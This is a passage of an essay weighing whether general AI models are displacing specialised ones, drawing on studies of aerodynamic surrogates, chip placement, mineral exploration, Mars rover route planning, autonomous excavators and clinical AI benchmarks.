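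Surrogates are much less reliable on shapes unlike those in their training data. According to *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026), a change to the roofline, the front or the side mirrors can alter the surrounding flow enough to make it hard for a model trained on earlier designs to predict. *CarBench* (2025) tested 11 kinds of surrogate on thousands of simulations of eight types of car. In some tests, a surrogate trained on one type had to predict the flow around others. The researchers concluded that covering more types by adding data alone could take tens or hundreds of thousands of further simulations, and tens of millions of processor hours.

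Engineers can also fine-tune an existing surrogate for a new vehicle instead of training one from scratch, as developers do with language models. In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulations that differed from the original ones in vehicle shape, solver and flow conditions. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in fewer than half of the comparisons, and it made the surrogate less accurate on its original vehicles. They propose a method that mixes in old simulations resembling the new vehicle, and uses them only when they would adjust the parameters in the same direction as the new data.

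This result counts against the displacement view's argument from shared costs, because adapting an existing model does not yet reliably produce savings in car aerodynamics. Larger and more varied collections of simulations might change that.

*CarBench* measures a surrogate's error against simulations, which contain approximations, so even a perfect score would only mean that the surrogate matches its solver. Engineers still need a wind tunnel or a road test to find out how close a prediction is to the airflow around a real car.

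### The dispute over Google's chip-layout system

Surrogates have an agreed standard of comparison, but people have long argued about the right one for Google's system for laying out computer chips, now called AlphaChip.

A chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memory arrays, along with a huge number of much smaller components called standard cells. Engineers must decide where to put the macros, because a poor arrangement lengthens the wires and can make the chip slower or increase its power consumption. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, explain how AlphaChip does this. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying things and receiving a reward. The program divides the chip into a grid and places one macro at a time. Other software then positions the standard cells in clusters and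 works out a cost:

cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and congestion measures how crowded the wiring is. The weights are the ones Cheng and colleagues used. A lower cost gives a higher reward. This formula stands in for the chip's real speed, power and area, which engineers learn only after design software has routed all the wires.

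Google researchers claimed in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that their chip layouts were "superior or comparable to human experts". They published the method in *Nature* the next year. Cheng and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce it and reported in 2023 that older methods did better.

AlphaChip's creators, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), replied angrily in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had not run the method as *Nature* described it. Their main objection was that the critics had skipped pre-training, the practice on other chips that lets AlphaChip improve with experience. They compared this to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. Cheng and colleagues responded by repeating their own work, and the updated version passed peer review in 2025.

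| Google's objection to the 2023 tests | What the critics did in the update |
| --- | --- |
| No pre-training | Used the model Google had released, pre-trained on 20 blocks from its own chips |
| 26 programs gathering experience, against 512 in *Nature* | Used 256, and allowed longer runs |
| Training stopped too early | Doubled the suggested number of training rounds, from 200 to 400 |
| Outdated 45- and 12-nanometre chip technology | Added tests in 7-nanometre technology |

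The main alternative to AlphaChip in these tests was simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s. It makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros, and keeps those that improve it. Early on, it also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor one. Cheng and colleagues compared the methods on three chip designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. Annealing scored better than the pre-trained AlphaChip on the cost function in six of the nine cases and produced shorter wiring in seven, although AlphaChip did better on a measure of signal delays in more than half. On the two larger designs, human experts produced better layouts than AlphaChip in five of six cases.

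AlphaChip also used far more computing power. One design took the equivalent of 21,507 processor-hours, compared with 896 for annealing and fewer than three for a commercial program from Cadence. A low cost score did not reliably indicate a good chip. Among 30 layouts that already scored well, the rank correlation between the cost score and the final measures of quality ranged from 0.05 to 0.40, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

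Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is that the company uses it to design its own chips. Goldie and colleagues report that three successive generations of Google's AI chips included 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts, and that its engineers adopted seven more for another processor. They argue that a company would not risk a multibillion-dollar chip project to support a research paper. In a blind internal test in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. According to Goldie and colleagues, *Nature* investigated the complaints about the paper and in 2024 published an addendum that upheld it. Cheng and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that they knew of no published case of outsiders reproducing the paper's claims.

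Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean were defending their own invention, and Kahng helped to create one of the older programs that Google claimed to have beaten, so both sides have something at stake. Both may also be right about what they tested, since AlphaChip could work very well on Google's chips, where engineers have private designs to train it on, and still do worse than well-tuned conventional software on the public ones. But outsiders can't check Google's tests, so the public evidence favours the critics. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) treats expert quality as a goal that such methods have yet to reach, and suggests learning the reward from experts' layouts instead of using a simple formula.

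Neither outcome would support the case for general AI, because every program in the contest was specialised. But the dispute weakens the assumption that specialised AI must be better than specialised software without AI. A buyer should ask how a specialised AI product compares with both general AI and specialised software that doesn't use AI.

### Choosing where to drill

Prospectors have found most of the large mineral deposits that show at the surface. The remaining large deposits are buried under rock or sediment, and drilling is the main way to confirm them. Drilling is also one of the most expensive parts of exploration, so a company that needs to drill fewer holes can save a lot of money.

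*Bayesian deep learning integration of geophysical and drilling data for 3D prediction* (Veshchezerova, Barashov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the Kogodai copper prospect in Kazakhstan that combines samples from 45 drill holes and several trenches with electrical surveys. The samples give the copper content directly, but only along narrow lines. The surveys cover much more ground but measure copper only indirectly, by recording the rock's resistivity (how strongly it opposes a current) and chargeability (how well it briefly holds a charge). Copper at Kogodai occurs in sulphide minerals, which can affect both.

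The researchers combined all the data in one three-dimensional map and trained a network to predict copper content, resistivity and chargeability at every point. The network is Bayesian, so each parameter has a range of plausible values instead of a single value. They draw many sets of parameters from those ranges and compare the resulting maps. The prediction is fairly robust where the maps agree, and another hole would be especially informative where they differ. The system picked out a main band of copper and several smaller candidate zones. The researchers work for the company that developed the system and the company that holds the exploration licence, and they say the maps should guide drilling and not serve as estimates of how much copper is there.

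A planner can then choose the next hole by how much it should reduce uncertainty. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*

where the sum runs over the competing explanations and *p* is the probability of each. Suppose a geologist thinks that a known layer of ore continues either north or east, with equal probability. The entropy is 1 bit. A hole right beside the known ore would hit copper in either case, so it would leave the entropy at 1. Now suppose that a hole further north would hit copper with a probability of 90 per cent if the layer runs north, and 10 per cent if it runs east. A hit would raise the probability of "north" to 90 per cent, a miss would lower it to 10 per cent, and the entropy would fall to 0.47 bits either way. The northern hole is the better choice, although it has only an even chance of finding copper.

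Mern, Corso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Intelligent prospector v2.0* that investors give small exploration companies more money when drilling produces encouraging results. These companies therefore often have reason to drill where they expect such results. Several of the paper's authors worked for KoBold Metals, a US company that uses AI to look for copper and other metals.

Their planner begins with hypotheses that geologists write, for example that the area contains one or two grabens, which are sunken blocks of ground where the ore may be thicker. It generates many possible deposits that fit each hypothesis. After every hole, it gives more weight to the deposits that match the sample. It then considers possible sequences of future holes and results, and recommends the hole with the highest expected profit. It can also recommend developing the mine or abandoning the project. Informative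 holes tend to score well because they prevent expensive mistakes, even though reducing uncertainty isn't the planner's stated aim.

Mern and colleagues tested the planner on 17 simulated deposits, comparing it with a plan that drilled 36 holes in a regular grid before deciding. The planner was as accurate in deciding whether to develop the deposit, and needed fewer than half as many holes. In one example it reached a decision after nine. This is a good result, but the comparison is rather weak, because a competent geologist would also change the plan after seeing the early samples.

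The planner did badly when none of its hypotheses was right. In one simulation it abandoned a very profitable deposit because none of them included a second zone of rich ore. The researchers added a safeguard, an extra hypothesis in which copper is scattered at random. Geology isn't random, so if this hypothesis fits the samples better than all the geologists' hypotheses, those must be wrong. The program can then alert the geologists, but it can't generate a better hypothesis. A general language model might suggest one, so it could complement the planner rather than replace it.

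KoBold's record in the field is harder to assess. Its best-known project is Mingomba, a copper deposit in Zambia. Mern and colleagues report that the planner helped to characterise the deposit, but they could not disclose how because work there was continuing. When KoBold bought its stake, Mining Technology reported that Mingomba was formerly the Lubambe Extension Project, and that people already claimed it was the world's highest-grade undeveloped large copper deposit. Mining Indaba's *KoBold Metals breaks ground on $2.3 billion Mingomba mine* (2026) therefore can't be quite right in crediting the company's AI with identifying the deposit after KoBold acquired the project in December 2022.

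The AI may still have helped to show how large and rich the deposit is. KoBold's president, Josh Goldman, told Fortune (2024) that Mingomba resembled Kakula, a major mine in the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo, in size and grade. By May 2026 KoBold had begun construction, though it had not yet operated a producing mine. It expects to produce more than 300,000 tonnes of copper a year, but the ore lies about 1,700 metres down in a very wet region, and the engineering studies won't be complete until early 2027. A fair test of the AI would compare how many holes KoBold and its competitors drilled per discovery, and would include the prospects KoBold abandoned.

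### Driving on Mars

A signal can take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover in real time. Instead, human planners study images of the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They send this plan to the rover, which follows it and sends back the results.

The Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021, also has a specialised navigation system called AutoNav. As the rover moves, AutoNav builds a height map of the ground ahead, compares possible paths and steers around obstacles between waypoints. It can only use terrain within the rover's view, so it can't plan very far ahead and needs waypoints from another source.

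In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove on Mars along routes planned by a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude. The rover covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover. Claude analysed images from a satellite orbiting Mars and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path.

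Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers first gave the model information they had gathered over years of driving. Claude then built the route from ten-metre segments, critiqued and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in a programming language that rover planners use. The engineers ran the plan through a simulation of the rover that checked more than 500,000 variables, and they made minor changes. Ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers divided that part of the route more finely. NASA's announcement says the route was created "without the input of human route planners", but this is true only of the version Claude produced before the engineers changed it.

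Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate this method will halve planning time. That figure is a forecast, and two successful drives are too few to show how often the model would make a dangerous mistake. A single such mistake could be serious. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

The drives are nevertheless some evidence against the view that exploration needs only specialised AI. JPL did not have to train a new model to read Martian terrain, because Claude, which people also use for email and financial analysis, could do it with the right information. But the drives better support a limited use of general models than the displacement of specialised systems, because Claude stayed on Earth, people and a simulator checked its work, and AutoNav was still available for the driving itself.

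### Excavators without operators

A self-driving excavator has to act quickly around people, so its builders can't rely on having a day to check each plan before the machine moves. Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company led by former Waymo engineers, makes a kit that lets an excavator work by itself. Nearly all the evidence about the kit comes from the company and its customers.

Sacra's *Bedrock Robotics*, a profile for investors, says the contractor first uploads a plan of the finished ground and draws a boundary around the work area. Sensors above the cab scan the surroundings. According to ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Moves Earth With Autonomous Excavators*, these include lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and the excavator uses GPS to find its position. A neural network then turns the sensor data and the plan into movements of the arm, bucket and tracks. A Bedrock representative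 told The Robot Report that the system learns to imitate the best human operators.

The excavator halts automatically if a person or an unauthorised object comes too close, and stays still until they have moved away, a company spokesperson told Fox News. If it gets stuck, it contacts a person for help. Distinguishing authorised objects from unauthorised ones is difficult, because the excavator's job may include loading trucks. It has to let the right truck come within reach of the bucket, and still stop for a worker who steps out from behind the truck.

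No excavator can handle every site, so its maker has to state where and how it may work. Engineers of self-driving vehicles call these conditions the operational design domain. The limits below are invented, but a declaration for an excavator might look something like this:

| Condition | Limit | What happens at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place | Inside the mapped boundary | The controller blocks any movement across it |
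| Task | Bulk digging to an approved plan | An operator takes over near buried pipes |
| People | Nobody within 15 metres | The machine stops |
| Visibility | Sensors can detect a person at 30 metres | The machine stops and alerts a supervisor |
| Ground | Slopes of up to 10 degrees | The planner rejects the route |

Speed matters more for the driverless haul trucks that carry rock around mines. A truck's stopping distance is

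*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the time before the brakes act, and *a* is how quickly it slows down. With a delay of half a second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, a truck travelling at 20 kilometres an hour needs about 10 metres to stop. At 40 it needs about 36. If dust cut the range of the sensors to 30 metres, the truck could continue at the lower speed but not at the higher one. A permitted speed therefore means little without a statement about visibility, load and slope.

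Someone also has to enforce these declarations. A software boundary can stop an excavator from leaving the site, but it can't detect a gas pipe that the contractor left off the plan. Machinery law can hold a manufacturer responsible for the limits it declares, but the contractor still has to follow them.

Bedrock first ran its machines under human supervision. Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test* reports that excavators weighing 20 to 80 tons had moved more than 65,000 cubic yards of material at a factory site in Arizona, loading trucks that people drove. In August 2026 the company announced its first work with nobody in the cab, at sites in Texas and Nevada. *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) lists a water-treatment plant and two large earthmoving projects. The machines clear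 ground and make rough cuts, leaving more detailed work for later.

These deployments show that an excavator can do useful work by itself, but not that it works faster or more cheaply than a person. ENR reports that the Arizona project was already showing results in productivity, but measuring those results would require the number of machines and the hours they worked, as well as the total of 65,000 cubic yards. A useful comparison would give the volume moved per machine-hour by the AI and by skilled operators on similar ground, including time spent waiting for remote help.

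Autonomous machines have also not yet been shown to make construction safer. Bedrock points out that construction workers make up 7.5 per cent of the US workforce but account for 20 per cent of workplace deaths, so they die at work at about three times the rate of other workers. Taking the operator out of the cab protects the operator but not people on scaffolding, and it could increase the danger to people on the ground if the machine fails to detect them.

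It will take a long time to find out whether autonomous excavators are as safe as those with human operators. After *N* hours without a serious injury, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*N* per hour. If excavators with human operators caused one serious injury per million hours, a company would need about three million hours without one to show that its machines were no worse. A fleet of 20 excavators working day and night would take 17 years. Near misses and unnecessary stops are much more frequent, so companies could publish those figures now, giving regulators some evidence to judge until there is enough injury data.

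### What keeps each system narrow

A car-aerodynamics surrogate is narrow mainly because of its data. *CarBench* suggests that similar methods could apply to aircraft and turbines, so the network's design isn't the obstacle. But a surrogate trained only on cars has no information about turbines, and widening it would require thousands of new simulations. It also outputs only pressures, forces and similar quantities. AlphaChip is even more limited because its only possible action is to place a block on a grid.

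Physics and geology limit the prospecting systems. The Kogodai network depends on how sulphide minerals respond to electricity in one kind of rock, and that relationship may not hold at another prospect. KoBold's planner uses a mathematical method that also appears in self-driving cars and aircraft collision-avoidance systems, but each use needs its own description of the possible states, actions and rewards, which a person has to write.

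An AI-controlled excavator's abilities depend on its hardware as well as its software. However good the software becomes, it controls only an arm, a bucket and a pair of tracks. This limit would weaken if developers used AI models for robots that were trained across many machines, because the same software could then also operate a crane.

None of these limits applied to Claude, the model that planned the Mars drives. The engineers narrowed only how it was used. They chose its inputs, accepted only rover commands as output and checked every command before sending it.

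## Whether general models now outperform specialised ones

A hospital that wants an AI assistant to answer doctors' questions can buy one made for medicine or use a general-purpose chatbot. On the displacement view, the general model should perform better. Several research groups have compared the two, and they disagree about which is better. These studies test written advice, which is only part of what specialised systems do.

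### The comparison in *Nature Medicine*

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both products search medical sources and write an answer from what they find. The test set combined exam questions from MedQA with prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations built by OpenAI. In HealthBench, a grader checks each answer against a list of criteria. The general models did better than the clinical products, and GPT-5 scored highest.

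One *Nature Medicine* reviewer said the study had "fundamental flaws", according to its *Peer Review File* (2026). An OpenAI model graded the answers to OpenAI's own benchmark, and another OpenAI model came first. Both sets of questions were public, so the general models might have been trained on them. The researchers also used an API, the direct connection that programmers use, to question the general models, but typed the clinical tools' questions into web pages, where hidden instructions and length limits can change the answers.

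The researchers then replaced the single grader with a vote among three models from different companies, moved to newer general models, and dropped the statistics that treated two products as representatives of a whole class. They also added 100 questions that clinicians had asked at work and that had never been public. Twelve US physicians, three per answer, scored the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. For comparison, the researchers included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results.

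| System | Type | Average score out of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General model | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | Search summary | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical tool | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical tool | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. The systems did not differ significantly in how often their answers were harmful or contained made-up information. OpenEvidence's lowest score was for clarity, where it averaged 2.84, and the researchers think its problem was communication rather than knowledge.

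UpToDate's score is harder to interpret because it refused to answer 19 per cent of the questions, while the general models refused between 1 and 3 per cent. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest mark, UpToDate's average on the questions it answered would be about 3.68, as good as the best general model. If they gave each refusal a 2, it would be about 3.44, still slightly behind. A doctor with a patient waiting may well regard a refusal as a failure, though refusing to answer is different from giving bad advice.

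The physicians also agreed only weakly about individual answers. Their agreement was between 0.10 and 0.20 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, although their marks were usually within a point of each other. This doesn't undermine the ranking much, because the average over 100 questions is more reliable than any single mark.

The source of the 100 questions is a more serious problem. Clinicians at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, had put them to its private version of GPT. People tend to take a question to the tool they expect to answer it well, and a clinician who wanted to check a guideline may have opened UpToDate instead. The sample could therefore favour general models even though the physicians judged the answers fairly.

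The objection about web pages also remained after the revision. The researchers replied that the clinical tools had no public API. They declined the reviewer's suggestion to match the answers' length and format, because the format is part of what a clinician gets from the product. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that OpenEvidence publicly accused them of bias and "irredeemable" failings in their methods. The company has an interest in the result, but another group of researchers also reached the opposite result.

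### When the questions came from OpenEvidence

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 practising US physicians to compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each physician saw questions from their own specialty and did not know which systems had answered. The main test used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. The researchers measured each system by its win difference:

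win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

For example, a system that wins 45 comparisons out of 100, loses 20 and ties 35 has a win difference of 25 per cent. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7 per cent, compared with −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also led on the other four measures, and its lead was largest on the quality of its sources, where it scored 38.8.

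GPT-5.5 may have done badly partly because its answers were short. Its answer was the shorter one in 83 per cent of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer. But OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, so length doesn't explain its lead over them.

This time the sample may favour the specialised tool. The questions came from people who had chosen OpenEvidence, and the company ran the survey. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2 per cent completed the evaluation. Those who did may differ from the rest. But Feng and colleagues had no affiliation with the company, fixed their analysis in advance and published the questions, answers and ratings. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, but by a smaller margin.

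The physicians also compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions and again preferred OpenEvidence, with a win difference of 14.1 per cent on accuracy. In the *Nature Medicine* study, general models had done better on questions from the same collection. The two studies used different versions of the systems and different judges. Feng and colleagues relied on physicians, whereas Vishwanath and colleagues used a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the three general models in the test.

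AI judges favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight general models answer the 620 questions that Feng and colleagues published, then had each model rank all eight answers without being told who wrote them. They measured bias by taking the average rank the other seven models gave an answer and subtracting the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others ranked an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the bias was 2. Because all the models ranked the same answer, a model would not appear biased just because it wrote well.

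All eight models showed the bias, which averaged 1.22 places. It persisted whether or not the judges had a list of criteria to follow. In the *Nature Medicine* study, each general model had one such judge among the three, and neither clinical tool had any. A majority vote reduces the problem, but a biased judge can still decide the result when the other two disagree. One reviewer wanted the physicians' scores to be the main evidence and HealthBench only a supplement, and the researchers agreed.

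### Counting harmful mistakes

In *First, do NOHARM*, a third group of researchers (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harm could follow from acting on the advice. They began with 100 cases based on messages from primary-care doctors to specialists at Stanford, and listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in them, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a drug. At least three physicians rated each action on a scale from 1, meaning that doing it could cause severe harm, to 9, meaning that leaving it out could.

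An AI system then writes advice for each case, and a grading program matches the advice to the list. The score combines precision, the share of the recommended actions that were appropriate, with recall, the share of the appropriate actions that the system recommended:

*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Actions count for more when the possible harm is greater, with weights of 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Suppose a case calls for one action of each kind, and a system recommends the mild and moderate ones but omits the severe one. It has covered two of the three actions, but its recall is 9/33, or 27 per cent. Even if it recommended nothing inappropriate, its *F*<sub>1</sub> would be 43 per cent.

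In the first version, from December 2025, a clinical tool called LiSA, from the medical-reference company AMBOSS, led narrowly. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* gives its score as 62.3 per cent, against 59.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of the *Nature Medicine* reviewers asked Vishwanath and colleagues to discuss why their result differed from this one. LiSA did not lead on every measure. PPC Land reports that it made 11.9 severe errors per 100 cases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash made 11.8.

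The 2026 revision gives clearer evidence in favour of the clinical tools. It adds 1,000 variants of the cases, with details changed in ways that should not affect the advice, and covers newer general models and four clinical tools. The clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error, and as a group they outperformed the four best general models. Irrelevant changes to the cases also affected them less. Across all systems, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 per cent. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37 per cent of cases.

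AMBOSS announced in *Independent benchmark* (2026) that LiSA had again ranked first, ahead of OpenEvidence and two other clinical tools. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the four in severe errors, so that ranking is not a good basis for a hospital to choose between them.

Most severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. A general model did better when the researchers instructed it to give complete advice. The clinical tools did worse with the same instructions, probably because their makers had already written better ones. Better instructions explain only part of the clinical tools' advantage, since these tools stayed ahead when the general models also had the researchers' instructions.

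The clinical tools did better even though the grading program used Google's Gemini models, which might have been expected to favour general models. Wu and colleagues also tested some products by hand, and every product with both results scored lower by hand than through an API. They ran the two kinds of test at slightly different times, so product updates may explain some of the gap. But the gap supports the complaint that Vishwanath and colleagues put the clinical tools at a disadvantage by testing them through their web pages.

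| Study | Source of the questions | Who judged | Which did better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Nature Medicine* study, clinicians' questions | A hospital's private GPT system | 12 physicians | General models |
| Feng and colleagues | OpenEvidence | 149 physicians | OpenEvidence |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 version | Doctors' messages to specialists | A program using physicians' ratings | Clinical tools |

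Neither kind of tool was better across all these studies. Each did well on questions asked by its own kind of user, and the clinical tools did better in the study whose questions came from neither kind of AI product. This is some evidence against the prediction that general chatbots will quickly replace clinical tools, at least for written medical advice.

For patients, the choice of tool may matter less than how doctors use it. Wu and colleagues gave 101 physicians cases to solve, some with GPT-5.4 and some without. Physicians did better with AI, but they often left out good advice it gave them, and many scored below the AI alone. On average, they sent it fewer than two messages per case.

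### Products and the models inside them

None of these three studies compares narrow ability with general ability. A *Nature Medicine* reviewer pointed out that OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are large language models at their core, so the researchers changed the paper's title. Doximity, which sells a rival assistant, collected 1,315 comparisons by physicians for *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026). In 67 per cent of them, the preferred answer was rated nearly the same as the other or only slightly better. Doximity considers this unsurprising because the products rely on comparable language models.

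A clinical tool might therefore lose to a general model because its underlying model is older, its search is poor or its answers are badly organised. It might win because it adds better sources and instructions to a model much like its rival's. Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these explanations is right, because the companies keep the designs private.

This limits what either side can claim. OpenEvidence's success suggests that specialised products can survive competition from general ones, but OpenEvidence may need a general model to work. A poor result for UpToDate doesn't show that a system trained only on medicine would fail.

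Image models give a cleaner comparison, because researchers can often see how developers trained them. *Can Common VLMs Rival Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared general models that take both pictures and text with medical versions of similar design. The medical models did better on the kinds of scan in their training data. After a little fine-tuning, the general models matched or overtook them, and in some tasks adapted well to kinds of scan that were new to both. The models were small and fairly old, so the result is weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026. It does suggest that medical training helps most on material similar to what it covers, which is consistent with hospitals' worry that models will fail on data unlike their training data.

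### A programming contest

Outside medicine, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares OpenAI's specialised model o1-ioi with a later general model from the company. o1-ioi entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI built it by training its general reasoning model, o1, further on programming, then adding procedures designed for the contest. The system wrote thousands of candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, and used tests and scores to choose which to submit.

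Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points, around the middle of the human contestants. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the score rose to 362, just enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's next general model, o3, scored 396 within the 50-submission limit and without o1-ioi's hand-designed procedures. In training, o3 had itself learned some checks, such as writing a slow but simple program and comparing its results with those of a faster one.

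This is close to what we would expect from Sutton's argument about built-in human knowledge. The engineers' procedures helped at first, and then a model with more training no longer needed them. But o3 was newer as well as more general, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. A fairer test would tune o3 for the contest in the same way and see whether it improved. The result shows that expert-designed additions can become obsolete within months. It doesn't show that a purely narrow programming model would lose, because both models descend from general ones.

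### Text or measurements

One explanation for the overall pattern is that general models do better at jobs that consist of reading, writing and reasoning, while specialised systems do better at those that depend on measurements. General models learn mostly from text, which includes a great deal about medicine and programming but much less about the pressure on each part of a car or the faint shadows in a mammogram.

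MedGemma has the same design and size as Gemma 3, the general model it was built from, so comparing the two is a rough test of the explanation. Medical training raised the score by about 14 points on written exam questions and by about 50 on photographs of the retina. These gains aren't strictly comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers, but a difference this large is what the explanation predicts.

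Weather forecasting is another example. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a specialised AI model alongside its physics-based one, and reported that the AI model was up to 20 per cent better on some measures. The model starts from the observed state of the atmosphere, predicts how it will change over the next few hours, then repeats the step from its own prediction. It learned to do this from decades of numerical weather records. A written description of a storm could not replace that data, even with a very capable language model.

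Mammography and car aerodynamics are similar, though the available evidence doesn't compare specialised models with a leading general model in either field. The FDA's list includes no large language models, but that doesn't prove that one would perform badly. In a trial using MASAI's scans, a general model could do better or worse than the specialised one.

Some cases fit the explanation badly. The clinical tools that did well in two of the three medical studies were doing written work, where general models ought to have the advantage. One can save the explanation by saying that those tools are general models inside, but then it no longer predicts which product a hospital should buy. The Mars drives are an exception in the other direction, because Claude, a general model, planned them largely from measurements. (No specialised planner competed with it, though.)

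General models seem to do well when the relationship between question and answer appears often enough in their training data, whether the data are words, pictures or numbers. For example, scientists write a protein's sequence as a string of letters, which any chatbot can read, but to predict the protein's shape, AlphaFold also had to learn from structures that researchers had measured in laboratories over many years. Most of medicine's written knowledge is in books and journals, so general models can learn it with almost no extra data collection, while scans, simulations and drill samples have to be collected and labelled.

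If this is right, the specialised systems' advantage is less secure than the contrast between text and measurements suggests. Google made a general model much better at grading retinal photographs by adding medical images to its training. A developer of general models could do the same with mammograms if it obtained enough of them. The resulting model could read the scan and also discuss the patient's history.

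Specialised systems would still be cheaper to run, which matters more to an engineer comparing 100,000 car shapes than to a radiology department, which has fewer images and more money to spend on each.

Specialised systems may therefore be best protected when their owners keep their data private, as a mining company may do with its drilling records. But hospitals can license their scans to several developers, and governments publish many weather records.

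## Whether training makes a narrow system general

Specialised systems might also become more general as developers keep training them to do their jobs better. If training a mammogram reader or an excavator produced abilities outside its job, a rule allowing only narrow systems would slowly lose its effect. Drexler expected hard optimisation for one task to keep a system narrow, while Aguirre expects a strong push on capability to increase generality as well.

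People who predict that narrow AI will become general may mean that training on one task creates ability at others, so a developer could end up with a general system by accident. They may also mean that a system can't become excellent at one task unless its developers train it broadly. A developer who wanted an excellent specialised system would then have to build a general one on purpose, and a ban on general systems would make some specialised systems worse.

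### A skill that networks learned only with easier ones

The clearest evidence that a narrow skill can need broader training comes from a puzzle that Michaud and colleagues gave a neural network. The network must report the parity of certain bits in a string of ones and zeros, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The first few bits are switches, each assigned to a set of positions in the rest of the string. If one switch is on, the network must report the parity of the bits at its positions, which is an easy task. If several are on, it must report the parity of the bits at all their positions together, which is the composite task.

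A small version has two switches and the six bits 101101. Switch A stands for positions 1, 2 and 5, and switch B for positions 3, 4 and 6.

| Switches on | Bits to read | Number of ones | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | Odd |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | Odd |
| A and B | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | Even |

A network can get the last answer by counting ones across all six positions. But if it has already learned the two easy tasks, it only has to compare their answers. The total is even if they match and odd if they differ.

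The real experiment had four switches and 64 further bits. Each switch stood for four positions, so the composite task covered 16. The researchers didn't tell the networks which positions mattered, and parity makes this very hard to discover because a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than chance. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four.

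Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal shares of the four easy tasks and the composite task. The 27 that learned the composite task typically needed no more than 200 million examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone had learned it after two billion examples.

According to the researchers, the first layer of a network works out the four easy parities and the second layer combines them. Networks with only one such layer did learn more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded instead of 27. But 19 is far more than none, so the easy tasks must also have helped in some way that doesn't depend on one layer combining another's answers.

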